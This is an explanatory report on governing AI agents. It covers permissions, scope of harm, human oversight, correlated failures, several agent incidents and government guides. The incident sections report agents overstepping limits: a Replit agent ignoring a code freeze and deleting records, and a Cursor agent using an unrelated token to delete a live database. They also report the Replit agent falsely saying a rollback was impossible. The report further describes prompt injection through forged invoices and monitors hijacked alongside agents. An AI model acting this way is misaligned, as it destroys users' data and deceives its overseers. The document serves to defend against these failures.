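# Governance controls for organisations running many AI agents, scaled by potential harm

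## Agents, permissions and the scope of harm

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, planning a step, carrying it out and using the result to plan the next one. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers, process invoices and book travel. If a chatbot gets a refund wrong, someone can still discard its answer before any money is sent, but an agent with access to the payment system can send the refund itself. The deployer (the organisation that put the agent to work, whether it built the agent or bought it) then has to recover the money. Governing agents means deciding what each one is allowed to access and who is responsible for what it does.

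Large companies have gone furthest in scaling AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey from May and June in which 40 percent of respondents from companies with at least 1 billion dollars of annual revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. Surveys that rely heavily on executives, as this one does, tend to overstate adoption. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that 35 percent of businesses with ten or more employees used any kind of AI in June 2026, while a survey of senior executives had put the figure for British firms at 71 percent. Only 18 percent of businesses in the ONS survey used large language models. The ONS doesn't count agents separately, but agents need a language model, so at most about 18 percent could be running them.

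### What an agent can reach

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans, and the harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back in. A deployer can build a checkpoint into the harness to make the agent wait for a person. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools, memory and services. What the agent can do with a tool depends on the agent's permissions, the technical grants that let it read, change or use a particular system.

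A furniture wholesaler might use an agent to process supplier invoices. At first the agent can only read invoices and purchase orders, so if it fails, somebody reads a wrong report. Then the wholesaler lets it draft payments for a clerk to release. A failure now wastes some of the clerk's time, or costs the price of an invoice if the clerk isn't paying attention. Finally, the wholesaler lets the agent release payments itself, and a failure can cost whatever is in the account. The potential harm grows with each new permission, even though the model and its skill at reading invoices stay the same.

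The scope of harm is the most damage that one failure of an agent could do, given what the agent can access. Many writers call it the blast radius. A better model makes a failure less likely, but it does not reduce the scope of harm if the agent can still access the same money in a bank account.

Permissions that look safe separately can also be dangerous together. If the read-only agent is given an email account, it can send the wholesaler's price list to a competitor, perhaps because a forged invoice contained hidden text instructing it to (an attack called prompt injection). For some agents, nobody can write a tidy list of permissions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for deployers from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents whose main tool is a whole computer with a browser, where they can take any action a person could.

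Reversibility is whether anyone can undo an action, and how much they lose in doing so. An agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email that gave a customer the wrong price, and if the customer accepts, the company may have a contract. Coding agents have deleted live company data, and the damage from a deletion depends mostly on the backup. A company with last night's copy loses a day of orders, while one with no copy outside the agent's reach may lose all of its data.

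Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without a person's approval. A hotel's pricing agent that changes room rates overnight has more autonomy than one that only suggests rates to the manager. An agent can have a lot of autonomy but little scope for harm, or the reverse, though people easily confuse the two because the most worrying agents have a lot of both. IMDA gives the example of a software agent that can search and read any file on its own but can't write to any of them. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. This second agent has less autonomy than the first but can do more damage if the person approving its actions isn't paying attention.

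Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. For example, an agent booking a sales trip needs a payment card for an afternoon, with a limit near the price of the trip. IMDA adds the rule of thumb that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Least privilege is hard to apply because most authorisation systems use permissions fixed in advance, while an agent's needs change during a task. It is therefore tempting to grant every permission the agent might need at the start.

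### Preventing, checking and repairing

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical agent whose user asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

The agent could not have bought the ticket if it had lacked payment permission or if its card had a 60-dollar limit. Isolation also limits harm, because an agent that runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to other systems, can damage only the sandbox. Shavit and colleagues also suggest time-outs, after which an agent stops until a person reauthorises it. None of these controls depends on the model behaving well, which is why IMDA would rather see a deployer block a tool through access controls than write a prompt telling the agent not to use it. However,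 Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent barred from some action could email a person and persuade them to do it. Every block also prevents some useful work, such as buying a stand mixer that costs more than 60 dollars.

Other controls check the action. Human approval means a person must accept a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Monitoring means recording and examining what agents do, during or after the action, so that someone can intervene. A reviewer would have settled the cheesecake case in seconds if an approval request had mentioned a flight to Tokyo. But reviewers have limited attention. Reviewing 10,000 actions a day for 30 seconds each takes 83 hours, which is full-time work for more than ten people. A company with that workload and only two reviewers has reached oversight saturation, which means its agents produce more actions than the reviewers can examine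 properly, and the reviewers start approving actions without checking them.

A second AI model can do some of the monitoring, but Shavit and colleagues estimate that using the same model as the agent to read everything the agent writes could double computing costs. Malicious text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor when the monitor reads it.

The remaining controls limit or repair damage, or make someone responsible for it. Rollback restores the earlier state, and shutdown keeps the agent from making things worse. Shutdown can be complicated because the agent may be partway through a task. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is arranging a meeting of five people and is switched off after sending two invitations. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback beforehand, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. An accountable owner is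 a named person or office that answers for the agent's actions. The owner has an incentive to set the other controls properly and can be contacted at any hour if something goes wrong.

Shavit and colleagues also propose that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. This is a good rule because if nobody can undo a payment, monitoring that finds the error an hour later is too late to prevent the loss, and the deployer has to rely on caps and approval.

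*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (OpenAI, 2023) appeared when agents could still do rather little, but it already contains much of today's vocabulary. It proposes seven practices: testing whether an agent suits the task, restricting its actions and requiring approval, setting cautious defaults, making its activity legible, monitoring it automatically, making its actions traceable to someone, and keeping the ability to switch it off. It aims for at least one human or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) addresses the narrower problem of knowing what agents are doing. It proposes identifiers that show which agent is behind an action, real-time monitoring that flags breaches of clear rules or usage caps, and activity logs for working out afterwards what happened. It also raises the concern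 that stopping an agent may leave running any sub-agents it started for part of a task. Both papers are useful for their concepts, but they leave many questions open and OpenAI had a commercial interest in the subject. Neither paper tests its proposed controls, so evidence that they work has to come from elsewhere.

### Two hundred agents or one

How much control an organisation needs depends on both how many agents it has and how much harm one failure can cause.

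Suppose a company runs 200 agents that sort support tickets. Each takes 50 actions a day, one action in 10,000 goes wrong, and an error costs 20 dollars to put right. That makes 10,000 actions and one error a day, so the company loses 20 dollars a day on average. Now suppose a small firm runs a single agent that takes 5 actions a day with the same error rate, but these actions move money, and a bad one loses 2 million dollars. The sum is the same:

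average daily loss = agents × actions per agent × error rate × cost of an error

For the small firm's one agent, the expected loss is 1 × 5 × 1/10,000 × 2,000,000, or 1,000 dollars a day, which is fifty times that of the two hundred agents combined.

| | 200 ticket agents | One payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 10,000 | 5 |
| Average time between errors | 1 day | 2,000 days |
| Cost of one error | $20 | $2,000,000 |
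| Average loss a day | $20 | $1,000 |
| Average loss per action | 0.2 cents | $200 |
| Chance of a year without an error | practically none | about 83% |

The payment agent in the bottom row is the most dangerous. The ticket agents make mistakes most days, and everybody in the office knows it. The payment agent will probably get through its first year without a mistake, and it has a 40 percent chance of getting through five. A manager who judged the agents by track record would therefore trust the wrong system. The payment agent's average loss of 1,000 dollars a day is also misleading, because the small firm loses nothing on most days and then 2 million dollars at once, which it may not have. Averages are a fair guide only for a firm that can survive a loss of that size.

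The loss per action shows roughly what a check is worth. Suppose a human check costs 5 dollars and catches every error, though no real reviewer does. Checking all the ticket actions would cost 50,000 dollars a day and save 20. Checking the payments would cost 25 dollars a day and save 1,000, and even a reviewer who missed half the errors would save 500. A spending cap does better still. If no payment can exceed 10,000 dollars, the average loss falls from 1,000 dollars a day to 5, even if the model makes the same mistakes.

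All these numbers are invented, and a real deployer would find the error rate hardest to estimate. The scope of harm is usually easier, since the deployer can look up the account balance and the card limit. Even rare errors add up over long tasks, as Shavit and colleagues note. At one error in 10,000 steps, a 100-step task fails about 1 percent of the time.

### Agents that fail together

The ticket agents' average loss of 20 dollars a day can also conceal rare, large losses. If their errors are independent, the company will see six or more in one day about once every four and a half years. But if all 200 agents run on the same model with the same instructions, a single problem, such as a redesigned form or a bad update, could make them all fail at once. If that happens on one day in 10,000, all 10,000 actions fail that day and the company loses 200,000 dollars. If it loses nothing on the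 other days, the average is still 20 dollars a day.

Shavit and colleagues give the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbots fail 1 percent of the time, with a few staff handling those cases by hand. When a shared fault takes down all the chatbots at once, lending stops because the company has too few staff to take over. It would have been hard to argue for hiring more beforehand, since routine operation gave no sign of the danger.

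How alike are the errors of identical agents? In an experiment for *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents on the same model forecast the same 50 questions, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean identical ones. A standard formula turns that into an effective number of independent agents:

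effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

The formula gives an effective number of about 1.4 for ten agents and still less than 1.5 for 200, so adding agents hardly helps. A market of ten honest agents got 67.6 percent of the questions right, no better than the 70.2 percent that one agent got alone. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for financial markets, where the errors that agents share don't average out however many agents there are.

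Buying from several suppliers may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because two sensible forecasters working independently may each give an event a 20 percent chance, and if it happens, both are wrong in the same direction. Forecasting is also very different from sorting tickets. Two hundred agents working on different queues won't usually make mistakes on the same day, so the correlation for everyday errors is probably much lower than 0.68. The experiments are more relevant to the rare input that reaches every agent.

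A second agent that checks the first one's work may be a poor safeguard if both run on the same base model, because they can fail on the same input at the same moment and their agreement then looks like confirmation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this monoculture collapse. (Agents can also pass errors to each other, which is a separate problem and doesn't require them to be alike.) A checker that works differently, such as a simple rule that rejects any refund larger than the original purchase, doesn't share the model's weaknesses.

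Someone also has to monitor the agents as a group. Chan and colleagues observe that one agent quickly moving money or data may be harmless, but a great many doing it at once could overload a system, so they suggest raising a flag when collective activity passes a threshold. Shavit and colleagues suggest automatic shutdowns modelled on the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls. The ticket company could pause all 200 agents after ten errors in a day. Independent errors would almost never trigger the pause, and if the company spots errors as they happen, the day that would have cost 200,000 dollars would cost a few hundred.

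## Coding agents that destroyed live systems

A pause after ten errors doesn't help if the first error destroys the company's database. Coding agents have done that, or something close to it, at several companies since 2025, and three of the cases are documented publicly in enough detail to follow step by step. A coding agent writes and runs software, so it often works near the live systems that customers depend on, called "production". Most companies also keep a test copy, often called a development or staging system, where mistakes do little harm.

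### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, spent about nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit's customers describe the program they want and the agent writes it, a practice known as vibe coding. The agent could change the app's live database directly. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's team had never imagined that the preview and live versions shared a database.

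Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but it kept changing code. After some of its database queries returned no results, it ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked about it, the agent replied that it had destroyed months of work in seconds, as Fortune (2025) reported, although the project was only nine days old. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but this was false, and Lemkin recovered the data.

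Replit didn't contest any of this. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on July 20 that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and a postmortem. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he also said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. That may explain its false answer about rollback. Replit started giving each app separate test and live databases, improved its restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode could enforce a code freeze.

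Replit's current documentation describes much tighter controls. The agent can't modify the live database directly, and for most apps it can read live data only through a read-only copy. But when a user publishes a new version of the app, the agent's changes to the structure of the test database carry over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so a user who approves them without checking can still delete a column of customer records.

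### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The second case is smaller and much more disputed. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported the story in early 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and GeekWire presented the newspaper's account alongside Amazon's. According to the four people, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole setup in which the service ran. The service was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee, whom The Decoder also quotes, said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

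In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted, and it did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. If so, someone had presumably changed the default or approved the deletion.

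Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was denying only that it involved AWS.

The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than their tone suggests. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an engineer might not have chosen to, and the newspaper's sources plainly thought the agent's judgement was part of the problem. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the permissions, while the sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check their claims. Tighter permissions would have stopped the deletion whether an engineer or an agent attempted it, so the practical conclusion for a deployer is much the same under either account. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer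 review for production access, which it presumably had not required for this work before.

The same argument arose again in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's retail website. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them had involved AI, and that the cause was again a user error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far.

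### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, published a long account about a day later, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine task in the staging system when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. This required an API token, a password that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

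Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account, including deletion. The agent deleted the live database with a single request, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. As far as Crane could see, the volume's backups were also lost, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

The rental firms discovered the deletion on Saturday morning, when customers were at the counter and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

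Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, reports that the company recovered all the data. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, also records that Railway helped recover the data.

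Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token effectively gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, some of them limited to one project and even one environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway seems to be right about projects and environments, but Crane may be right about operations, since none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to an operation such as editing domains. Even the narrowest token that could edit the live system's domains might therefore have been able to delete that system's data.

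Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway staff knew about this difference before the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that API deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

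### Which controls would have helped

Nobody has rerun these incidents with better controls, so the table below is a judgement from the published accounts.

| Control | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Would have prevented it | Little help if the job was on the live system | Already in place, but the token opened both |
| Narrower credentials | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it, on Amazon's account | Would have prevented it if the token could only edit domains |
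| Delayed deletion | Helps only if it covers single records | Might have shortened the outage | Would have left a short outage |
| Backups beyond the agent's reach | A restore did work | No reported data loss | Would have limited the loss to the newest bookings |
| Approval before destructive commands | Would have worked with an attentive reviewer | The same | The same |

The table omits written instructions because they had already failed. Lemkin's warnings did not stop the agent, and PocketOS's agent deleted data despite rules against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane concludes that such rules are advice to a model and that enforcement has to be built into the systems the model calls. IMDA also prefers access controls to prompts, and the two deletions are decent evidence for that preference.

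Separating test from live systems is the first step, and Replit's customers now get it automatically. But the separation fails if an agent working in the test system can get a credential for the live one. At PocketOS, the agent was working in a staging system but could read a file containing a credential that opened both. Using a newer model doesn't remove the danger either. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July 2026, describes an agent on Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one. The developer had given it unrestricted permissions, and backups restored only part of the data.

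Narrow credentials do best in the table, but they require the most foresight. Whoever creates a token has to know at that point what it can do, and Crane, who runs a software company, did not. Expiring credentials help, because a token that lasts an hour is probably useless by the time an agent finds it. Railway recommends that agents connect through a service that issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and leaves none on the user's disk. Crane distrusts that service too, saying that Railway built it on the same authorisation system.

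Delayed deletion, or soft deletion, requires much less foresight. The system hides the data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, during which the customer can restore it. This also works with the unattended scripts that Railway's customers run to delete things at night, which a compulsory confirmation would break. It does require some extra storage.

Even with a delay before permanent deletion, customers lose the service until somebody restores the data, and somebody has to notice the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday afternoon, before anyone is back in the office. Replit allows seven days to restore a removed database, which covers a weekend. A delay on deleting whole databases also doesn't protect against an agent that empties the tables inside one. Replit documents a separate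 procedure for recovering rows and tables.

Backups cover both kinds of deletion, provided that the agent can't reach them. Crane's complaint about Railway's volume backups was that they had the same blast radius as the original. A backup in a different account, with a password that appears nowhere on the machine where the agent works, would have survived. How much it saves depends on its age:

records lost = records added per day × age of the newest surviving copy in days

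A company that takes 200 bookings a day would lose about 18,000 of them if it restored from a three-month-old backup, and at most 200 if it restored from a nightly one. PocketOS could reconstruct some bookings from payment records, but some data can't be rebuilt this way. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server, and the show couldn't air.

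A deployer shouldn't count on a backup it has never restored. Railway held a copy of PocketOS's data at another site, and that copy saved PocketOS. But PocketOS didn't know about the copy and couldn't restore it alone, and Railway needed more than 30 hours to find out whether the restore would work. The customer who had lost a volume eleven days earlier heard that the deletion was permanent.

An approval step works only if the agent can't complete it itself. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, used to warn developers that a reset would erase all their data and then wait for them to type "y", which an agent can type as easily as a person. Prisma now refuses the most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a human explicitly consents. Madden (2026), a Prisma engineer, argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that these disasters are failures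 of tools and not of agents. Prisma has a commercial interest in this view because it sells a safer tool, though the PocketOS case partly supports it. That case also shows the limit of Prisma's fix, because Cursor's agent sent its request straight to Railway and would have bypassed any check inside a database tool. The check has to be in the system that does the deleting.

Crane wants that system to ask for confirmation by text message or email. These requests would carry little risk of oversight saturation, since companies rarely delete a live database on purpose.

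Nearly all the evidence for these fixes comes from the companies that made them. Railway says this failure can't happen again, and Replit says its agent can't modify live data. Both claims are believable because they describe simple technical blocks, but neither shows that an agent won't find another route, as PocketOS's agent did when it bypassed the safeguards on Railway's website.

### Nested containment

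Each of these controls can fail, so engineers put several around an agent, one inside another. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe five layers:

1. The process layer runs the agent in a sandbox, so that it can't interfere with other programs on the machine.
2. The file layer lets it open only certain folders.
3. The network layer lets it contact only certain addresses.
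4. Rate limits cap how many requests it can send to other services in a given time.
5. A budget cap limits what it can spend in total.

If an agent gets past one layer, the next should still limit the damage, but the layers guard against different kinds of harm. In the PocketOS case, the file layer would have prevented the deletion, because the agent would never have found the token. The network layer might have blocked the request to Railway, but an agent that maintains a system hosted by Railway probably needs to contact Railway. Rate limits and budget caps would not have helped, since one request did all the damage and cost nothing to send. They are useful against harm that builds up through repetition, such as a long run of wrong refunds. A deployer worried about deletion should focus on files and credentials.

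Limits on file access can also fail. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that silently redirect to other folders. An agent can follow a junction and delete files outside its permitted area without detecting the redirect, and a sandbox that checks only folder names can miss it too.

Containment also makes the agent less useful. An agent that can open only one folder can't fix a bug whose cause is in another. Without network access, it can't install the software libraries that most programs need or look up how an unfamiliar service behaves. Being unable to look things up can even make the agent more dangerous. Replit's agent had no access to Replit's documentation when it gave Lemkin false information about rollback, and a customer who believed it would have given up on data that was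 still there.

A good sandbox can let a deployer grant an agent more autonomy. Huang and Zhou cite OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, which has a mode that runs without approvals because the sandbox limits what it can damage. They recommend finding the tightest containment in which the agent can still do its job, which they call the central challenge. Their paper classifies designs but doesn't explain how to find that level of containment or measure how much harm any design prevents. One workable method is to start with very little access, log every request the sandbox blocks, and allow only what the task needs. This takes days of work, and the agent will be annoying to use in the meantime.

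Some jobs can't be done in a sandbox. If engineers ask an agent to repair a live service, as Amazon's apparently did, a sandbox that keeps the agent out of that service also prevents the repair. The remaining controls are a role that permits changes but not deletion, and a second person who reviews anything drastic.

### One agent in a small company

At PocketOS, a single agent lost the records that all the company's customers worked from. Amazon is thousands of times larger, but its agent interrupted only one service in one region. The difference is partly luck and partly how the companies' systems are organised. AWS is divided into 39 regions and hundreds of services, so a deletion in one place usually leaves the others running. A small company tends to have one database, one hosting account and a few tokens that give access to everything, because this is cheaper and nobody has had time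 to change it. One agent can then harm the entire company and the customers who rely on it. Crane says some of PocketOS's customers cannot operate without it.

Amazon's remedy, peer review, also suits Amazon better than it suits a small company. It needs a second engineer who is awake and understands the change, and a company with one or two developers may not have one. Delayed deletion and a nightly backup in a separate account work even if nobody is watching when the failure happens, so they are a better starting point for a small company.

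These three incidents don't show how often agents destroy live systems. They became famous because they were dramatic and, in two cases, because the victim wrote about it in public. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. That count doesn't give a rate without the number of agents that ran safely, and a company that quietly restores its backup has little reason to report anything. A small company can still see that its scope of harm is large without knowing the rate. It can list what its agent could delete, including with any password the agent might find, and check whether a copy would survive.

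## Two government guides: Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies

Once a company knows what its agent could delete or spend, it has to decide whether to use an agent for the job. Two government guides from 2026 give different advice on this decision. Singapore's IMDA tells deployers how to judge the risk of a job and match the controls to that risk. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States recommend many of the same controls, but they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk work for now.

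### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on January 22, 2026. The ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as part of a "practical and balanced approach" that leaves room for innovation. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after comments from more than 60 companies.

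The framework has four parts:

1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. The deployer decides whether the job suits an agent, then limits the agent's tools, data and freedom.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. The deployer divides responsibility among its managers, product teams, security staff and users, agrees with vendors on their share, and chooses the points where the agent must wait for a person.
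3. Implement technical controls and processes. The deployer builds the limits into the system, tests the agent, introduces it gradually and keeps monitoring it.
4. Enable end-user responsibility. The deployer tells users what the agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions. It also trains staff to keep the skills they would need if the agent stopped working.

The first part lists the risk factors and illustrates most of them with a safer and a riskier agent. IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable it is).

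| Factor | Raises | Safer agent | Riskier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Uses only internal or sandboxed tools | Sends data to outside services |
| Scope of action | Impact | Can only read a database | Can write to it |
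| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the company |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Lists action points from a meeting | Applies a subtle data-sharing policy |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Reads an internal knowledge base | Reads the open web |
| Outside operator | Likelihood | Built and run in-house | Run by a vendor who reveals little |
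| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent, fixed sequence | Several agents handing work to each other |

Access to external systems creates two risks. An agent that sends data out can leak it, and one that reads outside material can pick up malicious instructions. An agent with an email account poses both risks.

IMDA gives no weights and no cut-off, so two careful managers could rate the same agent differently. A company that wants a firm rule has to write its own, as the software company Dayos did for its IT tickets. Each company also decides for itself whether the risk remaining after all the controls is tolerable.

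IMDA prefers access controls to prompts partly because the model may ignore or lose track of an instruction and different users write different instructions. The same reasoning applies to procedures. A company can tell its agent to check the purchase order before every payment, but setting up the payment system to reject any payment without a matching order number works even if the agent skips the check. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to write down as rules, such as harmful content, because a second model may be better at detecting them. If a limit is unreliable, IMDA advises adding more monitoring or human review.

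IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow "becomes impractical at scale". It therefore recommends requiring human approval only at chosen points, such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. A delivery agent that picks a route twice the normal length, for example, would need approval first. Because reviewers come to trust an agent that is usually right, IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject requests and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds probably isn't reading the requests. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action.

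Deciding which actions need a person's approval is hard. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments, but a customer service agent sends messages all day, and a person who had to approve each one would soon reach oversight saturation. IMDA also describes a looser approach, in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. The deployer has to choose between the two approaches.

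### The Five Eyes guide

The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with two American agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. These five countries share intelligence in an alliance known as the Five Eyes. The guide appeared on May 1 and is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry.

The agencies sort the dangers into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more permissions than it needs or an attacker steals its credentials. Design and configuration risks come from how engineers assemble a system. For example, the software may check a permission once at start-up and keep relying on the result after it should have expired. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues a goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime, for example, might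 turn off security updates because they require a restart. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which let one error spread. Accountability risks arise when nobody can tell which agent caused a mistake, for example when several agents contribute to a payment and their logs are fragmented.

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with a hypothetical procurement agent that can approve purchases and write to vendors. For convenience, its organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and can use all the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so they trigger no alerts. Security engineers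 call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a more powerful program to act for them.

The damage from PocketOS's overly broad token was obvious within a day, but at the imaginary company, monitoring could miss the theft for months.

The most restrictive advice is in the introduction, where the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether the organisation could stop doing it. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), kept the same advice when it was updated in September.

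Until security practices, testing methods and standards mature, the agencies want deployers to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For example, an organisation whose agents pay suppliers could hold each day's payments overnight so that someone can cancel them in the morning, even though suppliers would get their money a day later.

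The agencies don't define "low-risk", and a task that sounds harmless may not be. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian AI assistant that was booking gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system without approval to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The task would have been low-risk only if the assistant had been unable to change other people's bookings. Deployers following the Five Eyes advice would therefore benefit from using IMDA's impact factors to assess a task's risk.

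The guide also contains a tension, because the agencies want agents kept to low-risk tasks yet recommend human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. For high-stakes actions, they recommend agreement among several agents as well as a person's approval. One explanation is that a low-risk job occasionally requires a drastic step. Another is that the agencies know many organisations will go further than they advise, since agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) itself advised on using agents in cyber defence, which is not low-risk, with live monitoring and a way to halt them. The restriction to low-risk tasks therefore looks more like a cautious default than a ban.

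For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest having several agents, rather than a person, approve the action. This is a weak safeguard if all the agents run on the same model.

### One invoice agent under both guides

Suppose the furniture wholesaler pays 400 supplier invoices a month, 300 of them for less than $1,000. Its agent reads emailed invoices and matches them to purchase orders. The owner now wants the agent to release the payments too.

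This agent is high risk on IMDA's impact factors because it works with money, sees suppliers' prices and bank details, can make changes outside the company, and makes transfers that are hard to recover. The likelihood factors are more mixed. The task is fairly simple and can follow a set procedure, but anyone can email the agent a forged invoice with hidden instructions. If a vendor runs the agent, the wholesaler may also know little about how it works.

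| Decision | Singapore | Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Use an agent at all? | Some jobs suit fixed software better | Consider other solutions, including dropping the task |
| Permissions | The minimum for the task | The minimum, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions |
| Identity | Unique and tied to a person, department or supervising agent | Unique and listed in a trusted registry |
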